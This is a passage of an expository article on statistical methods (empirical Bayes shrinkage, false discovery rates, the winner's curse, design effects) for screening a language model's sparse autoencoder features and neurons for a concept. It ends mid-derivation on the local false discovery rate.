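# Empirical Bayes Shrinkage and False Discovery Control in Screening a Model's Internal Features for a Concept

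## Why the top of a feature ranking misleads

Empirical Bayes shrinkage and false discovery control are statistical methods for studies that test thousands of candidates at once. Shrinkage pulls each noisy estimate towards what is typical of the whole collection, and false discovery control limits the share of errors among a study's reported findings. Geneticists, for example, use both to decide which of about 20,000 genes behave differently in healthy and diseased tissue. Since 2025 a few researchers have applied methods from this family to large language models, to identify which of a model's internal features are associated with a given concept, such as positive sentiment in a film review.

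Interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network's behaviour by what happens inside it. To study a concept, they commonly score every feature against it, sort the scores and examine the features at the top. Each score contains some sampling error, so sorting brings features with large errors to the top along with those that have large effects.

### From texts to a list of features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has its own list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses to compute new lists. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, each list has 4,096 numbers, and a single number seldom has a clear meaning.

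A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network that rewrites this list as a longer one in which nearly every entry is zero. With $x$ for the activations, it computes

$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}(x - b) + c), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\, f + b,$$

where the two $W$ are matrices of learned weights, $b$ and $c$ are learned offsets, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets most entries to zero. Training adjusts the weights until $\hat{x}$ lies close to $x$ while $f$ stays sparse. Each entry of $f$ is one feature, and its value on a token measures how strongly the feature fires there. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, worked with public SAEs that have 32,768 features for each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, about 1.05 million in all.

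Nothing in this training refers to any concept. *Position* (2025), a paper on the uses of SAEs, defines a concept as a quality that a text may or may not have, and an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. Whether a particular feature fits that definition has to be tested empirically, and a sweep is the usual way to look for one that does.

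Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran sweeps on 113 datasets of texts with yes-or-no labels. For each dataset they passed up to 1,024 training texts through a model, read off the SAE features at the last token, and gave feature $i$ the score

$$\left|\ \text{mean of } f_i \text{ over texts with the concept} \;-\; \text{mean of } f_i \text{ over texts without it}\ \right|.$$

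The researchers kept only the 16 or 128 highest-scoring features, from sparse autoencoders with as many as a million, and fitted a classifier to them. To name a feature, they had a language model write a short description of what makes it fire.

Other sweeps follow the same steps with a different score. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) lists correlations, differences in class means and per-feature tests as the scores practitioners use. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for recovering concepts, scores every feature by how well it separates two classes of text and keeps the top 16. Patel and colleagues ran a Mann-Whitney test on each feature to compare the rank order of its values in two groups. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) uses two stages. It first selects between 16 and 256 features by standardised difference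 in means, then fits a sparse probe (a classifier whose training drives most of its weights to zero) to give each remaining feature a weight. Because those weights depend on how many features enter the fit, the final ranking uses each feature's median position over several fits.

The units in a sweep can also be single neurons, which are already in the model and need no extra training. Researchers had largely turned away from them because one neuron often fires on several unrelated inputs. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons provide as sparse a set of features as SAEs do. In November 2026, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire) and *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, at Anthropic) both argued for returning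 to neurons. Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire, and found that it contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they chose neurons partly by their top-activating passages and used them to detect harmful text, generally with more success than keyword search and less than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons pose the same statistical problem as other features, because a large model has hundreds of thousands of them and anyone who picks a few by score is choosing from a very large number of candidates.

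### How many of the hits are chance

The labelled texts in a sweep are a sample from a larger population. Each feature has a true effect in that population, such as the difference in mean activation between texts with the concept and texts without it, and the sweep estimates this effect. The standard error is the typical size of the gap between the estimate and the true effect. A feature's z-score is its estimate divided by its standard error. A null feature has a true effect of zero, but its z-score will still differ from zero because the sampled texts happen to differ in ways unrelated to the concept. With enough texts, the z-scores of null features roughly follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

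The p-value of a feature is the probability that a null feature would produce a z-score at least as far from zero. A z-score above 1.96 or below -1.96 corresponds to p below 0.05. Lazic (2021), in *Why multiple hypothesis test corrections provide poor control of false positives*, warns against a common misreading: "a p-value is the probability of data, not a hypothesis". The 0.05 threshold fixes the share of null features that pass, but not the share of passing features that are null. A reader of the list needs the second share, which is the proportion of false discoveries on it.

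In an invented example, a sweep covers 10,000 features, of which 9,800 are null. The true effects of the other 200 follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, in units of the standard error. At p below 0.05, 5% of the null features pass, or 490. The z-scores of the features with true effects reflect both the spread of the effects and sampling error, so their variance is $3^2 + 1^2 = 10$ and their standard deviation is about 3.16. Each has a 0.535 probability of lying beyond 1.96 in either direction, so 107 of the 200 pass. Although only 5% of the null features pass, they make up 82% of the 597 features on the resulting list. The list also misses 93 features with real but mostly small effects.

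A researcher who keeps only the top of the ranking does better, to a degree that depends on where the list stops. These are the expected counts:

| Features kept | Smallest z-score kept (either sign) | Null | True | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.7 | 2 | 48 | 4% |
| 100 | 3.0 | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| 200 | 2.5 | 115 | 85 | 57% |
| 597 | 1.96 | 490 | 107 | 82% |

The largest z-score among the 9,800 null features is typically near 3.9, which would look like overwhelming evidence in a study of one feature (its p-value is about 0.0001). The first fifty entries are nearly all true features because about 43 of the 200 true features score even higher. If there were only 20 true features, the top fifty would contain about 43 null features and 7 true ones, but the researcher would still see fifty features in descending order of score. A rule such as "keep the top 16" returns 16 features for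 any label, even one assigned by coin toss.

One can roughly estimate the share of passes that are false without knowing which features are null. Lazic revives Steinfatt's 1979 proposal to divide the number of passes expected if every candidate were null by the number observed. Here that gives 500/597, or 84%, close to the true 82%.

Patel and colleagues compared questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered confidently and wrongly with questions it answered confidently and correctly. They marked a feature as significant if it had p below 0.05 and fired more strongly on the wrong answers, without adjusting the threshold for the number of features tested. If all 1.05 million features had behaved like the null features in the example, about 26,000 would have passed by chance, but only 357 did. This is probably because most SAE features fire on so few of the questions that the test could hardly return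 a small p-value for them. Calculating Steinfatt's ratio therefore requires the number of features that had a real chance of passing, which can be far smaller than the total number in the SAE.

The feature descriptions don't reliably show which entries are false, either. Of the top eight features Kantamneni and colleagues selected for the presence of the phrase "living room", one was described as "mentions of living rooms" and another as "objects and materials related to scientific experiments". The second looks like an accident of sampling, but it could just as well be a real hit with a poor description. In the same study, a feature that picked out Italian places almost perfectly was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors".

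### The winner's curse

Even a true feature at the top of the list usually has a smaller effect than its score suggests. This is called the winner's curse, after auctions in which several bidders estimate the value of the same object and the winner tends to be the one who overestimated it most. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00 in which the mean winning bid was $10.01. The error at the top grows with the number of competitors. In other auctions the paper cites, groups of six or seven bidders lost money, while groups of three or four made some.

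The same thing happens when features are ranked by score. Each score is a true effect plus an error, so selecting for high scores also selects for high errors. In the example, the 597 features that pass have an average absolute z-score of 2.6, while their true effects in the reported direction average 0.6. Most of that fourfold exaggeration comes from the null features, whose scores average 2.3 even though their true effects are zero. The features with real effects have an average score of 3.9 and an average true effect of 3.5.

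*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the size of the exaggeration for a related case, in which a system tries $K$ candidate changes and takes the one that measures best. On a fresh selection set the expected overstatement is

$$(1 - h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K .$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measured effects, $h^2$ is the share of their variance due to true differences, and $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. $\kappa_K$ is about 2.5 for 100 candidates, 3.2 for 1,000 and 3.85 for 10,000. If every candidate is null, $h^2$ is zero and the winning score is entirely error. Selecting by a threshold also biases accepted scores upward, even when there is only one candidate. The paper's example is a single candidate with true effect $-e$ and normal error of standard deviation $e$, accepted if its measured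 effect is positive. The error averages zero over all measurements but $1.53e$ over those that lead to acceptance.

In the simulations of *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of how to correct for selection in randomised experiments, the bias was largest with small samples, high noise and candidates of nearly equal merit. When one candidate was clearly ahead, the bias was small and the uncorrected estimate often had the lowest mean squared error. Some corrections made the winner look worse than it was. In a sweep of a model's features, the bias should therefore be small when one feature tracks the concept almost perfectly, and larger when hundreds of features have middling scores.

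Ranking cannot repair this, because the order comes from the same noisy scores. It can also add distortion when some candidates are noisier than others. *Decision System Engineering* reports that six of the fifty Pennsylvania schools with the highest test scores were among the smallest 3% of schools, four times their expected share. A small school's average varies widely by chance, so small schools are overrepresented at both the top and the bottom of the ranking. A sweep that ranks by raw difference in means favours noisy features in the same way. Ranking by z-score removes that advantage but mixes effect size with precision. A feature with an effect of 0.2 and a standard error of 0.04 has a z-score of 5. It outranks a feature with an effect of 0.6 and a standard error of 0.2, whose z-score is 3, even though the second may well be the one the researcher wanted.

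### Genes and features

Biologists met these difficulties when they began measuring the activity of thousands of genes in one experiment. Lazic describes such studies as having few samples but many tests, with around 20,000 genes tested in a single comparison of two groups. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, draws the parallel with SAEs, arguing that someone who searches 32,000 features for sentiment may find hundreds that appear to correlate with it, and that without correction most of them may be false. Brain imaging researchers faced similar problems, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts as a warning to interpretability researchers. Studies that use SAE features can also have few samples. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, uses about 10,000 SAE features to search open-ended survey answers for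 differences between groups, with a procedure designed to work with only several hundred answers.

Two differences between genes and SAE features affect how far the biologists' methods carry over. An organism's genes are fixed, whereas an SAE's features come from training, and researchers choose how many there are. Kantamneni and colleagues, for example, used SAEs with roughly 16,000, 131,000 and a million features on the same model. Training can also spread one concept over several features. Guo and colleagues point to splitting, in which several narrower features divide up the cases a broad one would cover, and absorption, in which a specific feature takes over some of the cases where a general one ought to fire. Either can leave features with dependent scores, so ten hits in a sweep may be parts of a single finding. Genes are correlated too, but the dependence among SAE features varies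 with how the SAE was trained.

The other difference favours the researcher. Tissue samples are expensive, while more text is often cheap to collect and run through a model, although survey answers and carefully labelled questions are exceptions. Using four times as many texts halves every standard error. In the example, the true effects would then have a standard deviation of 6 standard errors, and 149 of the 200 true features would pass at p below 0.05 instead of 107. But 490 null features would still pass, because 5% of them are expected to pass at any sample size, so 77% of the list would still be null. The larger sample helps more at a stricter threshold. The number of true features with z-scores beyond 3.9 rises from about 43 to 104, and only about one null feature is expected to pass with them.

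## From activations to one effect and one standard error per feature

The examples so far took each feature's estimated effect and standard error as given. Shrinkage depends on both, since it moves an estimate further when the standard error is larger. If the standard errors are three times too small, noise will look like signal and shrinkage will leave it almost unchanged. A sweep produces one activation for every feature on every token, while the label usually belongs to the whole text, so the researcher has to turn these activations into one effect and one standard error per feature.

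### One value per document

Most sweeps begin by pooling a feature's activations on all the tokens of a text into a single value. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, took the maximum, because it keeps the strongest activation and reduces the influence of text length and repeated cues. The maximum still depends on length, though. A feature that fires at random on one token in 1,000 will fire at least once in 18% of texts with 200 tokens and in 63% of texts with 1,000. If the texts with the concept are longer, such a feature will seem associated with the concept.

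The mean does not grow with length, but it dilutes brief signals. An activation of 10 on one token out of 200 becomes 0.05. Summing keeps repeated weak activations, which may be why it worked slightly better than the maximum for document search in *Latent Terms* (2026). Carlson records only whether a feature fired on any token of a text, because researchers do not yet understand well what the size of an activation means. This yes-or-no measure has the same weakness with long texts as the maximum.

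*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) reverses the order, averaging the model's own activations over a stretch of text and passing the average through an SAE once. The result differs from the average of the token-level features, because the SAE sets most entries to zero and a signal on one token may be lost in the averaging. It is best to choose a method before seeing any results, because trying them all and keeping the most impressive list also selects on noise.

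### Four measures of effect

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, gave GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, 300 prompts in which one person hands something to another and the model must supply the recipient's name. It failed on 61 of them. They averaged each of 24,576 SAE features over the last three tokens and compared the failed prompts with the 239 successful ones, so failure plays the part of the concept. These are the usual measures of effect for their top-ranked feature:

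| Effect | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 10.28 − 0.18 | 10.10 |
| Standardised difference (Cohen's *d*) | 10.10 / 3.45 | 2.93 |
| Difference in firing probability | 42/61 − 3/239 | 0.68 |
| AUROC | see below | 0.84 |

A difference in means is in the feature's own units of activation, which vary from one feature to the next. Cohen's *d* removes the units by dividing by the pooled standard deviation,

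$$s_{pooled} = \sqrt{\frac{(n_1-1)s_1^2 + (n_0-1)s_0^2}{n_1+n_0-2}},$$

where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of texts with and without the concept, and $s_1$ and $s_0$ are the standard deviations in the two groups. This can mislead when a feature is almost silent in one group. The published figures imply a standard deviation of about 6.9 among the failed prompts, twice the pooled value, because the many successful prompts contribute little variation. With equal numbers of failures and successes, the same feature would have a *d* of about 2.

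The difference in firing probability is easy to compare across features, but it ignores how strongly they fire. Ma and colleagues instead checked their ranking with a ratio of firing frequencies. This ratio becomes unstable when one frequency is close to zero. In the example it is 55, but it would be 82 if one fewer successful prompt had activated the feature.

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept has a higher value than a randomly chosen text without it, counting ties as half. The Mann-Whitney test uses the same quantity on a different scale, and *VFUSE* (2026) reports both for 12,288 features of protein models. If the value records only whether a feature fired, AUROC equals one half plus half the difference in firing probability between texts with and without the concept. That gives 0.838 here. Moghadasi and Ghaderi measured 0.839 with the full activations,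 so the strength of firing added almost nothing. AUROC also makes rare features look weak. A feature that fires in 5% of texts with the concept and 1% of those without has an AUROC of only 0.52.

### The standard error of a difference

For feature $j$, let $\bar y_{j1}$ and $\bar y_{j0}$ be its average pooled values over the documents with and without the concept. The estimated effect and its standard error are

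$$\hat\beta_j = \bar y_{j1} - \bar y_{j0}, \qquad \mathrm{se}_j = \sqrt{\frac{s_{j1}^2}{n_1} + \frac{s_{j0}^2}{n_0}} .$$

This is Welch's version of the formula, which lets the two groups have different variances. Suppose each group has 200 documents, with means of 0.50 and 0.38 and standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.5. The effect is 0.12, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.36/200 + 0.25/200} = 0.055$, and the z-score is 2.2. Documents in which the feature never fires count as zeros. *Tracing individual knowledge trajectories in a changing field* (2026) does the same when it compares how often terms occur in two sets of documents.

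For a fired-or-not value, each variance is close to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of documents in which the feature fired. Carlson used this kind of effect to compare people who had seen different versions of a message, with 1,033 survey answers and 12,005 features. The feature with the strongest evidence fired 13.2 percentage points more often in one group, with a t-statistic of 5.0, which implies a standard error of about 2.6 points. (A t-statistic is a z-score whose standard error comes from a small or moderate sample.) For *d* and AUROC, a bootstrap is often the simplest way to get the standard error. The researcher resamples whole documents many times, recomputes the effect each time, and takes the standard deviation of the results.

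Raw differences and their standard errors both grow with a feature's activation scale, so effect size and precision are rarely independent. This makes it harder to choose a prior.

### Why tokens are not independent samples

Someone who skips pooling and puts every token into the formula turns 400 documents of 200 tokens into a sample of 80,000. But the formula assumes independent values, and tokens from one document share its topic and style. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the standard correction from survey statistics, for texts grouped by author. It begins with the intraclass correlation,

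$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{between}}{\mathrm{Var}_{between} + \mathrm{Var}_{within}},$$

which for tokens is the share of a feature's variance that lies between documents. With $m$ tokens in each document, the true variance of the estimate is larger than the naive one by a factor called the design effect:

$$\mathrm{DEFF} = 1 + (m-1)\rho .$$

With 200 tokens per document, even a correlation of 0.05 gives a design effect of $1 + 199 \times 0.05 = 10.95$. The naive variance is too small by a factor of about 11, and the standard error by a factor of 3.3. The z-scores of null features then have a standard deviation of 3.3 instead of 1, and about 55% of them exceed 1.96 in absolute value. In the earlier example with 9,800 null features, about 5,400 would pass the 5% test instead of 490.

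The 80,000 tokens carry about as much information as 7,300 independent ones. Documents ten times as long would raise that only to about 7,900, so a researcher who wants more precision needs more documents. Unequal document lengths increase the design effect, because long documents contribute more pairs of related tokens. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) accounts for this by replacing $m$ with $\sum m_d^2 / \sum m_d$, where $m_d$ is the number of tokens in document $d$. If half the documents have 100 tokens and half have 300, this gives 250 instead of the average of 200, and the design effect rises to 13.5.

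The correlation occurs in language models and varies between features. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, counted how many consecutive tokens SAE features stay active for in five open models. The typical run became longer with depth through most of each network. Activations also had a component common to the whole sequence, which grew with depth. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how long the signal along a feature's direction stays elevated after the feature fires. It faded more slowly in natural documents than in sequences of sentences from unrelated documents. The rate also differed greatly between features, so no single correction factor will suit a whole sweep. *Priors in Time* (2025) points out that SAE training treats tokens as independent over time, but this doesn't make the resulting features independent.

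For fired-or-not values, what matters is the correlation between the yes-or-no outcomes, which can differ from the correlation between the activations. In one corpus, Noonan found that about 1,000 rows of text, drawn as whole documents, were equivalent to 217 independent rows when the threshold was the median and 621 when it was the 95th percentile. Rare firing may therefore reduce the problem, but it isn't guaranteed to. In a set of reading-comprehension questions, Noonan found almost no correlation between scores within a paragraph, but a correlation of 0.064 in whether they exceeded the 90th percentile.

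Pooling to one value per document avoids estimating these correlations. Geneticists reached a similar solution when they began measuring individual cells, many of which come from the same person. *Confronting false discoveries in single-cell differential expression* simulated two groups of samples with no difference between them, and methods that treated the cells as independent still found hundreds of "differentially expressed" genes. In *A balanced measure shows superior performance of pseudobulk methods*, Murphy and Skene (2022) corrected the simulations in an earlier comparison of methods and reran it. Pooling each individual's cells outperformed mixed models, which keep the cells separate and estimate the correlation between them.

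Whether documents are the right unit depends on how the researcher collected the data. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) gives two reasons to adjust: the study sampled groups and then individuals within them, or it assigned treatment by group. Both usually apply to a sweep with one label per document. If the labels belong to tokens, such as whether a word is part of a place name, the same document can contain both classes. The researcher can then take the difference between classes within each document and compute the standard error from the spread of those differences. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) uses one such contrast per text sequence to test how removing a feature affects a model's predictions.

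### Prompts from one template

The same error can occur at the document level, when documents are variations on each other. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) notes that test prompts often come from a modest number of templates and families of paraphrases, and recommends applying the same design effect. With 1,000 prompts from 20 templates and a correlation of 0.2 within templates, the design effect is 10.8, so the prompts provide about as much information as 93 independent ones.

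Moghadasi and Ghaderi's 300 prompts came from four sentence templates, with eight possible objects to hand over. After a strict correction for the number of tests, 146 features differed significantly between failures and successes. But the model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts that mentioned one object, "the keys", and on only 19 of the other 255. The top feature, whose automatic description referred to cryptographic keys, was responding to that word. When they removed the 45 prompts, only five features remained significant. Some of that drop must come from having just 19 failures left to analyse, but most of the original 146 features probably differed because so many of the failures mentioned the keys. They also generated the prompts with five random seeds, and the original top feature ranked first only once.

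Repeated answers to one prompt may also be correlated. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, sampled 50 answers to each of eight standard questions but treated the question as the unit of inference. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which keep the individual answers and account for the correlation within each group. A group of identical answers then counts as one observation, while uncorrelated answers give the usual standard error. Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few groups. *GYROval* (2026) cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum and reports that with 11 to 20, a nominal 5% test wrongly rejects 8% to 12% of the time. A sweep built on eight objects or four templates has far fewer groups than that, and adding prompts from the same templates does not fix the problem.

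### Features that rarely fire

Even with independent documents, the normal approximation fails for features that seldom fire. For example, suppose a feature fires in 2 of 400 documents, and 200 of the 400 have the concept. Under the null, both firings fall in the concept group with probability 0.25, both fall in the other group with probability 0.25, and otherwise they split. If we record only whether the feature fired in each document, the z-score can therefore only be about 1.4, −1.4 or 0. The normal approximation gives a two-sided p-value of 0.16 for a z-score of 1.4, but the exact p-value is 0.50.

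Fisher's exact test computes such probabilities directly by counting the ways the firings could be split between the two groups. It is valid at any firing rate, but it ignores activation strength and cannot detect an effect when there are too few firings. With 200 documents in each group, a feature needs at least 6 firings, all in one group, to reach p below 0.05, and 14 to reach p below 0.0001.

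A permutation test works with any measure of effect. The researcher shuffles the labels among the documents many times and counts how often the shuffled effect is at least as large as the real one. Shuffling labels across whole documents leaves the correlation between features intact. If prompts share templates and each template has one label, the researcher must shuffle the labels across whole templates. The p-value cannot fall below roughly one divided by the number of shuffles, so Nadaf describes a value of 0.0001 from 10,000 permutations as a floor rather than an estimate. The floor is higher when there are few templates. Eight templates, four with each label, allow only 70 arrangements, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/70, or 0.029.

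Both tests give trustworthy p-values, but shrinkage also needs an effect with a usable standard error, so it is simpler to drop features that fire in too few documents. Carlson removed features that never fired, and Enkhbayar kept only the 512 with the most activation energy, a measure of overall activity. Neither filter used the labels, which is essential. Under the null, the total number of firings does not predict how they divide between the groups, so filtering on the total leaves the false positive rate unchanged.

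Filtering on the number of firings in the concept group raises the false positive rate among the features that remain. Suppose a null feature fires in 12 of the 400 documents. It has about a 4% chance of splitting 10 to 2 or more unevenly between the groups, which is enough for p below 0.05. If the researcher keeps only features with at least 8 firings in the concept group, about 10% of the remaining null features with 12 firings will reach p below 0.05. Filtering on total firings avoids this problem but discards some features that do track rare concepts. If the minimum is low, though, the available documents could have revealed little about those features anyway.

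### Borrowing variance from other features

With few documents, the variance estimates are unreliable. Four documents in each group leave 6 degrees of freedom, the number of independent pieces of information behind a variance estimate. If the values are normally distributed, about 4% of features will by chance get an estimated standard error less than half the true value. In a sweep of 10,000 features, that is about 400, many of which will rank near the top by z-score.

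Geneticists often have samples this small, and many use limma, a software package that implements a method Gordon Smyth published in 2004. As Koenker and Gu (2024), in *Empirical Bayes for the Reluctant Frequentist*, describe it, limma assumes that the true variances of all the genes come from a common distribution, the inverse chi-squared, and estimates its two parameters from the whole dataset. These are a typical variance $s_0^2$ and a number of degrees of freedom $\nu_0$, which is larger when the genes' true variances are more alike. It then replaces each gene's own variance $s_j^2$, on $\nu$ degrees of freedom, with a weighted average:

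$$\tilde s_j^2 = \frac{\nu_0 s_0^2 + \nu s_j^2}{\nu_0 + \nu}.$$

This applies empirical Bayes to the variances and leaves the effects alone. Suppose a feature has a variance of 0.01 on 6 degrees of freedom, and the prior variance is 0.04 on 4. The moderated variance is

$$\frac{4 \times 0.04 + 6 \times 0.01}{4 + 6} = 0.022 .$$

With four documents in each group, moderation raises the standard error from 0.071 to 0.105. Before moderation, a difference in means of 0.3 has a t-statistic of 4.2 and a p-value of 0.005. After moderation, the t-statistic is 2.9. Limma compares it with a t distribution on $\nu_0 + \nu = 10$ degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value of 0.017. If a feature has an unusually large variance, moderation lowers its standard error, for example from 0.09 to 0.07.

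With 400 documents, the feature's own variance has 398 degrees of freedom, so the same prior would raise it only from 0.01 to 0.0103. Moderation is therefore useful mainly when labelled texts are scarce or when the independent units are a few templates rather than the individual texts.

SAE features may also fit limma's prior badly. The prior assumes that variances scatter around one typical value and do not depend on the means, but a feature's variance depends heavily on how often it fires. If values are recorded only as fired or not, the variance is about 0.01 at a firing rate of 1% and 0.25 at 50%. A common prior would therefore make rare features look noisier than they are and frequent ones less noisy. Limma also assumes that sample variances follow a scaled chi-squared distribution, which fails when most values are zero. A feature that fires in 2% of documents has an 85% chance of not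 firing in any of the eight, which gives an estimated variance of exactly zero. Letting the prior variance follow a trend in the mean, which limma allows, accounts for firing rate but does not fix the problem of zeros. For very small samples, it is safer to moderate only the variances of features that fire in most documents.

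## Estimating the distribution of true effects and shrinking each estimate

Each feature $j$ has an estimated effect $\hat\beta_j$ and a standard error $s_j$. Shrinkage combines these with a prior, the distribution of true effects across all features in the sweep. Bayes' rule then gives each feature a posterior, the distribution of its true effect given the data. The posterior mean is the shrunken estimate. In empirical Bayes, the researcher estimates the prior from the sweep itself.

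### A normal prior

In the simplest case, the true effects follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$, and each estimate adds a normal error with variance $s_j^2$. The posterior is then also normal, with

$$\text{mean} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s_j^2}\,\hat\beta_j, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{\tau^2 s_j^2}{\tau^2 + s_j^2}.$$

The shrinkage factor $\tau^2/(\tau^2+s_j^2)$ is close to 1 for a precise estimate and close to 0 for a very noisy one. The two features compared earlier have estimated effects of 0.2 and 0.6, with standard errors of 0.04 and 0.2 respectively. If $\tau$ is 0.2, the estimates shrink to 0.19 and 0.30. If $\tau$ is 0.1, they shrink to 0.17 and 0.12, and the order reverses. So which feature probably has the larger effect depends on how large effects usually are in the sweep.

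When all standard errors are equal, the shrinkage factor is the share of the estimates' variance that comes from true differences. This share is the $h^2$ in the winner's curse formula, and multiplying the winning score by it removes exactly the expected overstatement.

### Learning the prior from all the estimates

The variance of the estimates is $\tau^2 + s^2$, so a researcher who knows $s$ can find $\tau^2$ by subtraction. The James-Stein estimator of 1961 does essentially this. As Koenker and Gu present it, for $n$ estimates with standard errors of 1 whose squares add up to $S$, it multiplies each estimate by

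$$1 - \frac{n-2}{S}.$$

Shrinking three or more estimates lowers their total squared error on average, whatever the true effects are, though individual estimates can get worse.

Herbert Robbins's *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Statistics* (1956) treated the general case of an unknown prior of any shape. Koenker and Gu retell a small example of his from 1951. Each true value is either +1 or −1, and each observation adds an error with standard deviation 1. If you have only one observation, you can do no better than go by its sign, which is wrong 16% of the time. With thousands of observations, you can estimate the share of +1s from their average. If that share is three quarters, choosing +1 unless the observation is below −0.55 makes about 20% fewer errors than going by the sign.

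Koenker and Gu state a theorem that if a rule applies the same function to every estimate, its average loss over the collection equals its expected loss in a single problem whose prior is the histogram of the true values. For a sweep, the "prior" can therefore be the histogram of the features' true effects, without assuming that those effects were drawn at random.

A single normal distribution describes that histogram poorly in the running example, which has 9,800 null features and 200 with effects of standard deviation 3. The z-scores have a variance of 1.18, so $\tau^2$ is 0.18 and the shrinkage factor is 0.15. A z-score of 5 would shrink to 0.76, although nearly all features with that score have true effects of around 4.5. The total error falls because the method pulls the estimates for thousands of null features towards zero, but it also makes the estimates for the few features the researcher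 wanted far too small.

### Tweedie's formula

A formula named after the statistician M. C. K. Tweedie gives the right amount of shrinkage for a prior of any shape. *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011), by Bradley Efron, credits Robbins with first reporting it in 1956. Let $m(z)$ be the density of all the z-scores in the sweep, which is the height of their histogram after smoothing and scaling to an area of 1. Then the average true effect among features with score $z$, in standard errors, is

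$$E[\theta \mid z] = z + \frac{d}{dz}\log m(z).$$

The proof starts from $m(z) = \int \varphi(z-\theta)\,g(\theta)\,d\theta$, where $g$ is the prior and $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. Differentiating gives $m'(z) = \int (\theta - z)\,\varphi(z-\theta)\,g(\theta)\,d\theta$, and dividing by $m(z)$ turns the right-hand side into the posterior average of $\theta - z$.

The prior does not appear in the formula, so we only need the density of the scores. Where that density falls steeply, a score is much more likely to come from a smaller effect with a positive error than from a larger effect with a negative one. In the running example, about 38 features should score within 0.1 of 2.5, but only 12 within 0.1 of 3. The slope of $\log m$ at 3 is −2.27, so the formula shrinks a score of 3 to 0.73. The histogram is flatter further out, with 1.9 features expected near 4.5 and 1.4 near 5. The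 slope at 5 is −0.51, so a score of 5 shrinks to 4.49.

Shrinkage corrects the winner's curse because each shrunken value is the average true effect of features with that score, so choosing features by their scores introduces no further bias. For the 597 features that pass the 5% test in the running example, the shrunken values and the true effects both average 0.6 in the reported direction.

*Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* compares Tweedie's formula with a method that corrects each estimate using only the selection threshold. That method gives a z-score of 3 the same correction in every study with that threshold, whereas the correction from Tweedie's formula also depends on the other features' scores in the sweep. A score of 3 would shrink to 0.09 if 20 of the 10,000 features had real effects, and to 2.2 if 2,000 did.

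### Two groups and the local false discovery rate

Efron (2008), in *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*, divides the candidates explicitly into null and non-null. A share $\pi_0$ are null and have z-scores with density $f_0$, usually the standard normal. The rest have density $f_1$. The density of all the scores together is

$$f(z) = \pi_0 f_0(z) + (1-\pi_0) f_1(z).$$

In a narrow band of width $\Delta$ around $z$, a sweep of $N$ features should contain $N\Delta f(z)$ features, of which $N\Delta\pi_0 f_0(z)$ are null. The ratio of the two numbers is the probability that a feature with score $z$ is null, called the local false discovery rate:

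$$\mathrm{lfdr}(z) = \frac{\pi_0 f_0(z)}{f(z)}.$$

Efron applies this to a study of 6,033 genes in 50 healthy men and 52 with prostate cancer. Seventeen genes had z-scores between 3.1 and 3.3, where 2.68 null genes would be expected. The lfdr in that band is therefore about 2.68/17, or 0.16. To use more of the data, Efron's program locfdr counts the z-scores in narrow bins and fits a smooth curve to the counts, which gives 0.24 for the same band. Only 51 genes had an lfdr of 0.2 or less, although the fitted model implied about 422 non-null genes. Most of the other non-null genes had scores in the range where null genes outnumber them, so they could not be identified individually.

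For the running example, it is easiest to work with odds:

$$\frac{1-\mathrm{lfdr}}{\mathrm{lfdr}} = \frac{1-\pi_0}{\pi_0}\cdot\frac{f_1(z)}{f_0(z)} .$$

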